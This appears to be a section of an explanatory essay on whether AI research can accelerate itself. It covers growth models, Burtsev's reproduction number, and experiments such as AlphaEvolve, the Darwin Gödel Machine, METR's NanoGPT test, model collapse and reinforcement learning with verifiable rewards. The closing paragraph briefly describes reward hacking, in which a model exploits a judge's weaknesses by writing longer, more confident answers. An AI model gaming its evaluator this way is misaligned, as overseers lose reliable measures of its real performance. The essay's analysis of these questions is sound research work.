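Even the exponential growth depends on constant recalcitrance. Benthall showed that if recalcitrance also rises linearly with intelligence, growth settles at a fixed number of points a year, although by then the system is doing nearly all the work of improving itself. He thought this could happen if a system finds the easy improvements first and then has to search longer for each new one. He didn't consider the argument decisive, and it isn't, because the model doesn't establish how fast recalcitrance actually rises. But the model shows that a system could pass the crossover without an intelligence explosion.

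If effort is proportional to intelligence, growth is proportional to $I^2$ only if recalcitrance is proportional to $1/I$, so that each doubling of intelligence makes the next improvement half as hard. If recalcitrance is constant, effort has to be proportional to $I^2$, as in Moravec's model, where machines become both better and more numerous.

Bostrom expected recalcitrance to fall, and he thought the step from human level to superintelligence would probably take between minutes and years. Two of his reasons were that a human-level AI could quickly read the whole internet, and that its owners could buy much more hardware for it. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 6*, a commenter replied that developers would probably use up these easy gains before reaching human level. Later practice supports this prediction, since developers now train language models on much of the internet's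 text, with enormous amounts of compute, long before those models can do everything a person can.

### Removing the human bottleneck

A sharp turn could also come from automation, even if AI systems never become better designers than people. Suppose that a research project takes 100 days and AI makes half of the work nearly instant. The other 50 days remain, so the project goes twice as fast. In general, if AI makes a share $f$ of the work nearly instant, the speedup is

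$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

Automating 50% of the work gives a speedup of 2, 90% gives 10 and 99% gives 100. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, which comes from a similar calculation about running programs on several processors at once.

Automating the last few percent of the work speeds up research far more than automating the first half. If AI took over another 10% of the original work every year, research would go 1.1 times as fast after one year, 2 times after five, 5 times after eight and 10 times after nine. The speedup would be infinite in year 10. The growth equation gave the same numbers with $k = 0.1$. So a steady trend in automation can produce a curve that looks flat for years and then shoots up, even without a square law or feedback from one generation to the next. This is probably the best defence of the popular argument's claim that slow progress today is compatible with very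 fast progress later.

In practice, automated work isn't instant. If AI does its share ten times as fast as people, automating 50% of the work gives a speedup of 1.8, 90% gives 5.3 and 99% gives 9.2. The total speedup can never exceed 10, and the steep part of the curve disappears. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) builds this into an economic model where AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

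The main dispute is over how strong the bottlenecks are. The formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work, but they could change it. If writing code took no time, a team might run several versions of an experiment instead of spending a week deciding which one to try, and the speedup would be larger than the formula predicts. A contributor to the online discussion *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction* grants that excellent choices of experiment could partly make up for slow coding and slow runs, but thinks the slowest step can still hold back a complex process, since "a chain can't be as strong as its strongest link".

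The slowest step in research might be experiments and training runs rather than human work. If so, even after AI systems do everything that people used to do, research can go no faster than these allow. The curve would then have a literal knee, with a slow exponential before automation and a faster one after it, which is close to the sequence of phases that Ord considers plausible.

### When each gain leads to more than one further gain

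Automation can speed up research without making it keep accelerating. Research keeps accelerating only if each improvement in AI leads to more than one further improvement of the same size. Nuclear chain reactions have a similar threshold, and *Levels of AI self improvement* notes that people often compare recursive self-improvement to them. The reaction dies out if each splitting atom causes an average of 0.9 others to split, and grows if it causes 1.1. Epidemiologists use the same idea in the reproduction number, which is the average number of people each infected person infects.

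Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a reproduction number for AI research:

$$\mathcal{R}_{AI} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

He measures AI capability by the cost of completing a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard. The scale is logarithmic, so a gain of 0.01 means costs fall by about 1%. The three parts of the formula describe how such a gain affects later research.

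The recursive gain, $a$, is how much more productive AI research could become as AI capability improves. If $a$ is 3, a 1% gain in capability could make research 3% more productive. The operational closure, $\chi$, is the share of that potential gain that makes it through the research pipeline into a finished successor. Some is lost when AI-written experiments wait for a reviewer or computing time, or when their results fail evaluation. Closure is different from autonomy. A fully automated laboratory can have low closure if it produces a lot of bad ideas, and closure can be high with people involved if they check and use the AI's work efficiently. The hardening rate, $\sigma$, is how much less productive research becomes because the remaining improvements are harder to find.

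Suppose that $a = 3$, $\chi = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 1$. A 1% gain in capability could make research 3% more productive, but only half of that survives, which leaves 1.5%. The remaining problems are 1% harder, so the reproduction number is 1.5 and research ends up about 0.5% faster than before. If $\sigma$ is 2 instead, the remaining problems are 2% harder, so the reproduction number is 0.75 and research slows down by about 0.5%, even though the AI helps just as much.

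More literally, the reproduction number is the ratio of each gain to the one that produced it. Suppose a laboratory finds a trick that puts it 1% ahead of where it would otherwise have been. The lead gradually wears away, because the laboratory is now working on harder problems than it otherwise would be. With a reproduction number of 0.75, the lead produces another 0.75% before it disappears, which produces another 0.56%, and so on, for a total of 4% including the first 1%. With a reproduction number of 1.5, the later gains grow, from 1.5% to 2.25% to 3.4% and so on.

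This threshold is closely related to the exponent in the growth equation. Write the equation as $dA/dt = kA^p$, so that the square law is $p = 2$, and let $A$ be efficiency on Burtsev's tasks. If human labour and compute stay constant, and improvements feed back without delay, then

$$p = 1 + \chi a - \sigma$$

A reproduction number above 1 is therefore equivalent to an exponent above 1, which means super-exponential growth. The example with a reproduction number of 1.5 also has an exponent of 1.5. The square law would require the realised gain $\chi a$ to exceed the hardening rate by a full 1, a much stronger requirement than merely exceeding it.

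### Crossing the threshold without noticing

Burtsev's formula does not set the threshold at a particular level of AI capability. Two laboratories with equally capable AI systems could be on opposite sides of it if one makes better use of its systems' work or has more easy improvements left to find. In his basic model, hiring more people or buying more compute speeds up progress but leaves the reproduction number unchanged, because the easy improvements also run out faster. The speed of progress alone therefore does not prove whether the number is above or below 1.

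Growth doesn't jump at the threshold either. If the reproduction number is 1.1, the hardening rate is 2, capability rises by 0.1 a year on the logarithmic scale, and there is a half-year delay before an improvement helps with research, a laboratory's lead would take about 38 years to double. That is too slow to distinguish from ordinary progress. The delay also limits the loop's speed when research is very fast. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and the same delay, a lead can't double in less than about ten months, however much computing power the laboratory has. To go faster, the laboratory has to shorten the delay or raise the reproduction number.

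The threshold can also be crossed in the other direction. Burtsev illustrates this with scenarios in which today's capability is 0 and the limit of the current research paradigm is 1. He puts artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across a chosen set of tasks, at 0.5, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), which performs far better on the same tasks, at 0.8. He assumes that research gets harder as capability approaches the limit. Without feedback, AGI arrives in 2050, a date he took roughly from expert surveys. The scenarios differ only in their recursive gain. The reproduction numbers below follow from his formula.

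| Scenario | Recursive gain | Reproduction number now | At its peak | At AGI | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| Weakly above the threshold | 3 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 0.74 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 3.8 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

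In the smooth scaling scenario, the loop never amplifies itself, but it still brings ASI forward by about 22 years. So feedback can speed up progress a great deal without an intelligence explosion. In the next scenario, the reproduction number is above 1 only while capability rises from about 0.11 to 0.30, and it is well below 1 again when AGI arrives. The laboratory keeps its gains from that period, and the step from AGI to ASI takes 12 years instead of 72.

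Burtsev chose the recursive gains behind these dates to show different kinds of behaviour, because existing data can't separate the three parts of his formula, so the dates are not forecasts. The return below the threshold is also partly assumed, since any model with a fixed limit and a bounded gain will produce such a return. He acknowledges that a new architecture or training method could move the limit outwards and start another period of amplification.

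An industry can cross the threshold even if no laboratory in it does. Suppose a gain at either of two laboratories leads to 0.8 further gains at the same laboratory and 0.3 at the other, which copies the idea or buys the improved tool. Each laboratory would be below the threshold on its own, but every gain leads to 1.1 further gains across the two. For a larger group, Burtsev puts these numbers into a matrix and uses its largest eigenvalue as the reproduction number of the whole network.

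He compared three made-up networks of this kind. Closed laboratories that shared little took 6.1 years to get from AGI to ASI. Open laboratories that were individually below the threshold but shared a lot took 2.8 years, with 20% less research effort than the closed ones. Blocs of competing countries put in 20% more effort than the closed laboratories and reached AGI first, but they shared less than the open laboratories and then took about four and a half years to reach ASI. The exact figures depend on his made-up inputs, but the mechanism is realistic. AI companies hire one another's staff, read one another's papers and use some of the same tools, so measuring the loop inside one company could miss much of it.

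### Does the turn have to come at human parity?

AI progress can start accelerating before AI systems match human researchers. A system that is much worse than people at designing models can still make researchers more productive, and if enough of that productivity gain carries over to the next model, the reproduction number can exceed 1. People might still be choosing every experiment at that point.

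Parity isn't sufficient either. An AI-run process could produce models as good as those from a human-run one and still slow down, if further improvements became harder faster than the process became better at making them. A human-run process would slow down in the same way if nobody hired more researchers or bought more compute.

Parity with human researchers gives a developer a reason to hand over the remaining human work, and AI systems can work faster than people and run in many copies. If parity came suddenly, research could speed up a lot quickly, which might well look like a knee. If it comes task by task, which is more likely, the speedup will depend mostly on the tasks that still need people, and these could hold research back for years.

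## Can AI systems already design better AI systems?

AI systems have already improved parts of other AI systems, and sometimes parts of the process that trains their own successors. They have also carried out at least one research project with little human help. Nobody has yet shown an AI system working without human involvement to produce a whole successor better than itself.

Designing an AI system can mean several things that differ enormously in difficulty, and the popular argument doesn't separate them. Improving a component means making one part of a system or its training process better, such as the harness or the code that multiplies matrices. Running a research project means taking an open question to a result that other researchers accept. Producing a whole successor means making every decision involved in building a new model. For the feedback loop to work, the improved system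 must also be better at making improvements, and a model that was cheaper to train may be no better at this than its predecessor.

Automated design of AI components is older than today's language models. Neural architecture search, which became a popular research topic around 2017, uses a program to choose the layout of a neural network. In a well-known early version, one network proposed layouts, a computer trained a new network with each layout, and the proposing network learned from how accurately the new networks classified images. People chose the task, the building blocks and the score. Some of the new networks were as good as the best human designs, but they could only classify images, so none of them could design the next network.

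### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (May 2025) comes closer to a self-improvement loop because it has improved the training of the Gemini models that power it. People give it a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores each new version. The Gemini models propose changes to the program, and a database keeps promising versions as examples for later proposals.

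One of AlphaEvolve's targets was a kernel, a small program that carries out a frequent operation on a chip. Training Gemini involves multiplying large matrices, which the chip has to divide into smaller tiles. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and details of the chip, so engineers had written rules for choosing it. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule using half of a collection of real matrix shapes, and Google tested the result on the other half. According to the technical report, *AlphaEvolve*, the new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's overall training time by 1%. Google now uses the rule in production.

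These two figures imply that the kernel accounted for only about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only that much. On a three-month training run, a 1% saving is slightly less than a day. The saving in engineers' time may matter more. The work fell from several months to days according to the technical report, or from weeks to days according to the announcement.

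AlphaEvolve also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers an average of 0.7% of the computing resources in Google's data centres. It sped up one version of FlashAttention, a kernel for a central operation in language models, by 32%. It removed some unnecessary bits from a circuit for one of Google's AI chips, though other design software also found them independently. Its most original result was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49. Mathematicians had been looking for such an improvement for 56 years, so AlphaEvolve can do more than adjust settings.

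People chose all of these problems, and each had a score that a computer could calculate. The gains make computation cheaper, which lets Google train its next model slightly sooner or with slightly more compute. They don't directly make that model better at proposing changes to code, so they contribute only weakly to a feedback loop in which each AI system designs a better one.

Autoresearch, a 2026 project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, has produced speedups in nanochat, his small open-source program for training a chatbot. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, treats these speedups and AlphaEvolve's as anecdotal evidence. That seems right, since people are more likely to publicise a search that worked than one that found nothing.

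### An agent that rewrites its own code

The loop is more direct when an AI system modifies the part of itself that does the modifying. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a theoretical version, the Gödel machine, which rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaced the proof with a test of whether the change helps.

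Their system starts with one simple coding agent, made up of a language model and a harness with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, a fixed procedure picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The chosen agent studies the logs of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. If the resulting agent can still edit code, it joins the archive. The language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stays the same during self-modification, so only the harness changes.

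The score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, which tests fixing problems in real software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full Polyglot test, which covers several programming languages. The agents had learned, for example, to view selected lines instead of whole files, and to make several attempts at a task before using a model to choose the best. The best agent had scored 38% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search. Its lower score on the full test suggests that some of the apparent gain came from selecting the top scorer when scores were noisy. The SWE-bench figure also comes from tasks used in the search, so it may be somewhat too high as well.

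But the improvements also helped other models. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the new model scored 19% on SWE-bench with the original harness and 59.5% with the evolved one. With the original harness, it was therefore no better than the old model. The same change of harness raised the score of OpenAI's o3-mini only from 23% to 33%.

There is also some evidence that the agents became better at improving agents. In a control experiment, the original agent wrote every modification, even to agents that had become better than itself. Its early changes helped, but progress soon tapered off, while the self-modifying agents kept improving. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to demonstrating the loop in the popular argument.

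However, the evidence is indirect. Zhang and colleagues assumed that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at modifying itself, because both are programming tasks. Their own results cast some doubt on this. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than the agents that had produced them, so an agent's score was an imperfect guide to what its descendants would achieve. A later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, tries to address this problem. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it guides its search by the productivity of whole clades, each consisting of an ancestor and all its descendants.

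The agents could also change only the harness, not the language model or the rules for choosing which agent to modify next. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that make the modification procedure itself editable. Changing the model is much harder. Zhang and colleagues left it for future work because training a model takes so much computation, and each run already took about two weeks without it. Their best agent matched the best human-designed open-source agent, but not the best commercial ones. Newer models have since come close to the maximum score on SWE-bench, a much larger improvement than rewriting the harness achieved.

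### A 52-fold speedup and a 1.5% speedup

It is easier to test whether newer models are better at improving AI, because developers can give each one the same problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a test in which each new Claude model is given code that trains a small AI model and asked to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

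So later models are much better at this kind of work. The test doesn't show that the loop made them better, since people at Anthropic developed them, although with increasing help from Claude. Anthropic also notes that the 52-fold speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the original code is, and that it isn't a speedup in real training.

A harder test starts with code that experts have already spent a long time improving. METR (2026) used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight specified chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2. Some ideas invented for the speedrun have spread well beyond it, including the Muon optimizer, a method of adjusting a network's weights that AI developers have widely adopted.

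To compare AI agents with people at the same cost, METR defined an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which both would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent is the better investment. METR estimated that each 1% speedup takes people roughly 16 hours of work, or $2,500, based on interviews with two prolific contributors and a language model's judgments of the effort behind each submission.

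METR then gave six models a record from March 2026, with a training time of 85.56 seconds, and told them to improve it. Each agent had 32 processors and a budget of up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of experiments. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR reran their solutions. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a real speedup of about 1.5%, or 1.3 seconds, and GPT-5.5 about 1%. At METR's estimated rate, $10,000 of human work would have produced a 4% speedup.

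The expenditure horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work, which is very uncertain. METR calculated them for three different values:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The uncertainty doesn't affect the speedups themselves, which were small. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were good enough to include, but these accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's measured speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's, so the usable speedups were even smaller. He rejected one trick that stopped training as soon as the model reached the target, because it was too brittle. He praised GPT-5.5's redesign of the code that feeds data to the processors as the "coolest one". But he described most of the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with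 knobs", which would be less useful for training other models. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, most of them different combinations of a few settings.

METR acknowledges that its setup was inefficient, with experiments making up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. But it doubts that a cheaper setup would have produced much larger speedups, because the agents had mostly run out of useful ideas. The starting record also included some improvements made by AI, which left fewer for these agents to find.

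### Why running the agent twice doesn't help

Even if an agent can find a 1% speedup for less than a person would charge, running it a hundred times won't produce a hundred such speedups. METR explains this with what it calls an apple-picking model. An agent can find only certain types of improvement, much as a person without a ladder can reach only some of the apples on a tree. It finds those improvements quickly and cheaply, but running it longer then produces very little, while people can still find other improvements.

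The model predicts that agents will beat people on small budgets and lose to them on large ones, as happened on two earlier benchmarks, RE-Bench and PaperBench. This helps reconcile the 52-fold speedup with the 1.5% one. Anthropic compared Claude with a person who had only four to eight hours, on code with a lot of room for improvement, while METR compared its agents with what people could achieve for up to $10,000, on code already improved over 78 records. In the early part of the speedrun, when contributors were mostly adapting known techniques, a 1% speedup cost only about $200 of human work.

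The training code of a leading AI company is probably more like the late stages of the speedrun than like Anthropic's test, because many experts have already worked on it. AlphaEvolve's 1% saving on Gemini's training is consistent with this. That saving is worth a lot to a company that spends billions of dollars a year on compute, but it is too small to start runaway growth.

A feedback loop is still possible under the apple-picking model. A better AI can find improvements that the previous one couldn't, as happened in the NanoGPT experiment, where GPT-5 found no real improvement and GPT-5.5 found about 1%. But each generation can find only a limited set of improvements, and the loop amplifies itself only if those improvements let the next generation find enough new ones. Nobody has measured whether they do. The experiment also tested agents working alone, and METR thinks people and agents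 working together might do considerably better than either.

### Running a research project

Speeding up a program is only a small part of a research project. AI systems have also become very good at reproducing research that people have already done. CORE-Bench tests whether a system can reproduce the results of a published paper when given its code and data. Anthropic reports that scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later.

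The most impressive result on a new question also comes from Anthropic, in April 2026. It gave a team of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was how much the agents closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. If those were 60% and 80%, for example, a strong model that reached 70% under weak supervision would have closed half of the gap.

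Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. They proposed the hypotheses, designed all the experiments and shared their findings with one another. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

This goes well beyond improving a component, because the agents had to decide what kind of solution to look for. But the comparison was uneven, because two people working for a week put in perhaps 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' total. The agents also had a reliable number to improve, which most research questions lack. And the method they found did not transfer cleanly to the much larger models that Anthropic uses. An AI system's research would help it design its successor only if the results transferred to such models.

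Anthropic has also tried to measure judgement in everyday research. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions where a researcher had taken what turned out to be a detour. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the two choices. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's choice better than the researcher's 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

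The researcher had chosen poorly at these moments, so the choice was easier than usual to improve on. At another 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Neither set is a representative sample of research decisions. The trend across models suggests that their judgement is improving, but an AI system that took over all of a researcher's decisions would eliminate many good ones as well as bad ones.

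Anthropic argues that this may not matter much, because breakthroughs such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which Claude does well. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report, also attributes most past gains in algorithmic efficiency to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs.

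The speedrun is a good test of this argument, and the results don't support it very well. Since the nineteenth record, contributors have cut the training time by 57% through many small changes, none of which saved more than 8%. This is the kind of incremental progress Anthropic describes, yet the agents ran out of ideas after the equivalent of one or two contributions. Small improvements can also require judgement. The two people METR interviewed said most of their time went into ideas that failed, and one said the bottleneck was "ideas, not compute".

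### Producing a whole successor

In a trivial sense, AI systems can already produce complete AI models. An agent that runs the NanoGPT training code gets a working language model in under two minutes. But that model is far weaker than the agent and couldn't write the code that produced it. Similarly, von Neumann's automata below the critical size can only produce automata simpler than themselves.

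To produce a better model than itself, an AI system would have to run the whole development process. That includes deciding what to build, judging whether the results of small experiments will hold at large scale, and noticing if the finished model is worse than its test scores suggest. AI systems have done parts of this work. Anthropic reports that a routine upgrade once began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation, and within about two hours Claude had found the obscure setting responsible and confirmed a fix. Models also create some of the data used to train later models.

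Nobody has put all of this together without people. Anthropic says "We are not there yet" about AI that designs and develops its own successor, and sees the largest remaining gap in judgement about which goals to pursue. Anthropic has commercial reasons to make its models sound capable, so this admission is fairly credible. According to METR, Anthropic asked 18 people whether Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher, given three months of work on the surrounding software, and only 4 said yes. Genewein and colleagues likewise write that the automation of AI research by AI "has only just begun".

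The lack of a demonstration is weaker evidence of inability than it may seem, though. Full-scale training runs are so expensive that developers have little reason to hand one over entirely to an AI system as a test. A system could therefore be able to produce a successor some time before anyone lets it try.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish what AI could do from what developers let it do. They call AI R&D automatable when AI systems working alone can improve technology at least as much as human researchers can at the same cost. People might still do much of the work after that point, because of regulation or because companies are slow to change.

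This definition of human parity is more practical than the one in the popular argument because it can be tested one problem at a time, for example with METR's method. As agents improve, their returns should at some point stop diminishing faster than people's. Agents would then be the better investment at every budget, and there would be no expenditure horizon. METR argues that if this happened across all of the research and engineering behind a leading model, AI R&D would count as automated by many of the definitions in use. On NanoGPT, the best agents in July 2026 reached the expenditure horizon after about $3,300.

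An AI system that succeeds on such problems might still not produce successors that are better in general. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making training code more efficient, from the broad ones that matter for most economically valuable work. An AI system could get much better at optimising training code without improving as much at anything else. They also suggest that it might improve quickly at some kinds of algorithmic research and not at others, in which case the kinds it couldn't do would slow the loop.

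## Can a model trained on AI output surpass the model that made it?

AI learns from human work, but the systems it designs probably aren't limited to matching what people have already designed, as the most common reply to the popular argument claims. AlphaEvolve's new way of multiplying matrices can't have come from its training data, because nobody had found it before. The same reply holds that if developers train new models on AI-written text and code, each model will be worse than the last. This problem, known as model collapse, is real, but it depends on how developers use the AI-written data.

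### How a model forgets rare things

A model's output is a sample of everything it could have written, and samples tend to miss rare things. Suppose 1,000 human sentences include one about a rare bird, and a model learns the proportions perfectly. It then writes 1,000 sentences to train its successor. The chance that none of them mentions the bird is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. In that case the successor can't learn about the bird, and neither can any later model. If the bird is mentioned, there is a similar risk that the successor's own output will leave it out.

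| Sentences about a subject, out of 1,000 | Lost after 1 generation | Lost after 5 | Lost after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | almost never | almost never | almost never |

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues named this problem "model collapse" in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They proved that in a simple case like this one, repeated sampling eventually leaves a model that can produce only one output, even if every model learns its data perfectly. Real models also make mistakes, which their successors then learn.

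Their main experiment trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, further on Wikipedia articles. The model then wrote an artificial dataset of the same size, which they used to train the next generation, and so on. They measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts real text. Training on the real articles had reduced it from 115 to 34. When later generations trained without those articles, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. The ninth generation responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When each generation also saw a random 10% of the original articles, the damage was minor. Even the models trained without them predicted Wikipedia better than OPT-125m had before it saw any of the articles, so the AI-written data did pass on part of what the first model had learned.

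### Replacing the original data or adding to it

The difference that 10% made suggests that collapse comes from discarding the original data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* with small language models and a collection of children's stories. Each model wrote as many new stories as the original collection contained. The next model was worse when these replaced the previous stories. When the new stories were added to all the earlier ones, later models did as well as the first or slightly better. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the original data doesn't seem to need human authors to prevent collapse.

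Gerstgrasser and colleagues also worked out the error for a simple statistical model, linear regression. If $c$ is the error of the first model, the error after $n$ generations is

$$E_{\text{replace}} = cn, \qquad E_{\text{add}} = c\left(1 + \frac{1}{2^2} + \frac{1}{3^2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2}\right) < 1.65c$$

After 100 generations, the error is 100 times the original if each new batch of data replaces the old data, and 1.63 times if it is added to the old data. Adding data limits the error because the hundredth batch is only a hundredth of the accumulated data, and squaring the error makes its contribution smaller still. In an experiment with models that generate pictures of faces, however, adding data slowed the decline but didn't stop it.

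Developers have little reason to throw away their original data, so the drastic form of collapse probably won't stop the feedback loop. But according to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), accumulating too much AI-written data can still leave the final model worse than one trained on real data alone.

Models can also learn from one another, since the web contains the output of many of them. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, trained one model on science questions and another on school mathematics. They then retrained both for 15 generations on a mix of original data and text the two models had written. In two Llama models with a billion weights each, the science model's prediction error on mathematics fell from 2.0 to 1.4, and the mathematics model's error on science fell from 3.7 to 3.0. Each model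 stayed about as good at its own subject. Retraining on AI-written data alone raised the mathematics model's error on mathematics from 1.2 to 1.9.

A successor can therefore surpass the model that made it by acquiring knowledge from a different model. However, the two models' outputs also became more alike, and all the knowledge transferred between them came from the original data, so this kind of training spreads existing knowledge but doesn't add any.

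### How a check lets a student pass its teacher

These experiments trained each model on whatever the previous one wrote, right or wrong. If a model solves a certain kind of problem 5% of the time, a successor that imitates all its answers will also be right about 5% of the time. But if a program can recognise correct answers, a developer can have the model make 10,000 attempts, keep the 500 or so that are right, and train the successor on those. The check adds information about which answers are right, so the successor learns only from correct examples even though the first model is usually wrong.

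The quality of the check then limits how much the model can improve. If 5% of the generated answers are right, and the check accepts all of those and 1% of the wrong ones, 84% of the training examples are right. If it accepts 20% of the wrong ones, only 21% are. More rounds of training won't help if the same wrong answers pass every time, because the model learns to produce whatever passes.

AlphaZero, a 2017 DeepMind program for Go, chess and shogi, is the clearest historical example of a model surpassing the one that produced its training data. It was given the rules but no human games, and it learned by playing against itself. On each turn it searched through possible continuations, which gave better moves than its neural network would have chosen alone. The network then learned to predict both those moves and the result of each game, which was determined by the rules. This made the next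 search better. AlphaZero became far stronger than any human player. It always had suitable practice because its opponent improved whenever it did.

According to *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), successes like this in games encouraged the belief that language models could improve themselves in a similar way. The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A model attempts a problem several times, a program grades the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists test results for code, the validity of proofs and simulator scores among the possible checks. It names OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 among the systems that made such training central to AI development.

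In a common version of RLVR, each attempt gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its weight in training is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward for the group of attempts and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation. If two attempts out of eight are right, each of these has a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one has a weight of −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the weights are all zero (a tiny constant in the real formula prevents division by zero). The model therefore learns nothing from problems that it never solves, which are the ones it would most need to learn from.

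### New abilities or better reliability?

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR gives models new abilities or just makes them more reliable. Yue and colleagues gave models many attempts at each problem, before and after this training, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the original models solved more when given tens or hundreds. In one training run, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. The model had become better at finding solutions it could already produce but lost some of the rarer ones, much as in model collapse.

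Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. When Yue and colleagues read the original model's reasoning on 25 hard problems it had solved, they found at least one valid solution to 24 of them. They also found that training a model on a stronger model's solutions did extend the range of problems it could solve. This helps developers of weaker models catch up, but the developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to train on.

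Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, measured how standard RLVR changed the share of problems that five models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, solved within 256 attempts. The average change was −0.5 percentage points, but results varied widely. On the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics contest, one model rose from 12% to 37% and another fell from 20% to 10%. These figures are noisy because the contest has only 30 problems.

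Cai and colleagues then gave the models a small amount of outside information. In each of three rounds, they found problems at the edge of a model's ability, trained it on a teacher model's worked solutions to about 20 of them, and then ran RLVR. This raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points. Of 538 cases in which an original model had failed all 256 attempts, 226 became solvable, while 38 cases that had been solvable no longer were.

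*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defends the more optimistic view that RLVR can enable a model to produce solutions it previously could not, by making it better at the individual steps. If a problem has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If practice on easier problems raises its accuracy to 90% per step, it will solve the problem about 12% of the time. This is in practice a new ability, even though the model has only become more reliable at each step. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) also cites experiments where RLVR occasionally produced correct solutions that the original model could not.

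The feedback loop may not depend much on who is right. An AI system that designs an experiment correctly the first time is a much better researcher than one that needs a hundred attempts, especially if nobody can easily tell which attempt is correct. These studies also used models much smaller than the leading ones, so they don't show how much RLVR can improve the systems that matter most for the loop.

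### Where there is no cheap check

Most of RLVR's successes are in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. According to *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025), a key limitation is that fixed marking rules do not scale to complex tasks. Developers can use another model as the judge instead, but the model in training may then learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses (known as reward hacking), for example by writing longer and more confident answers.

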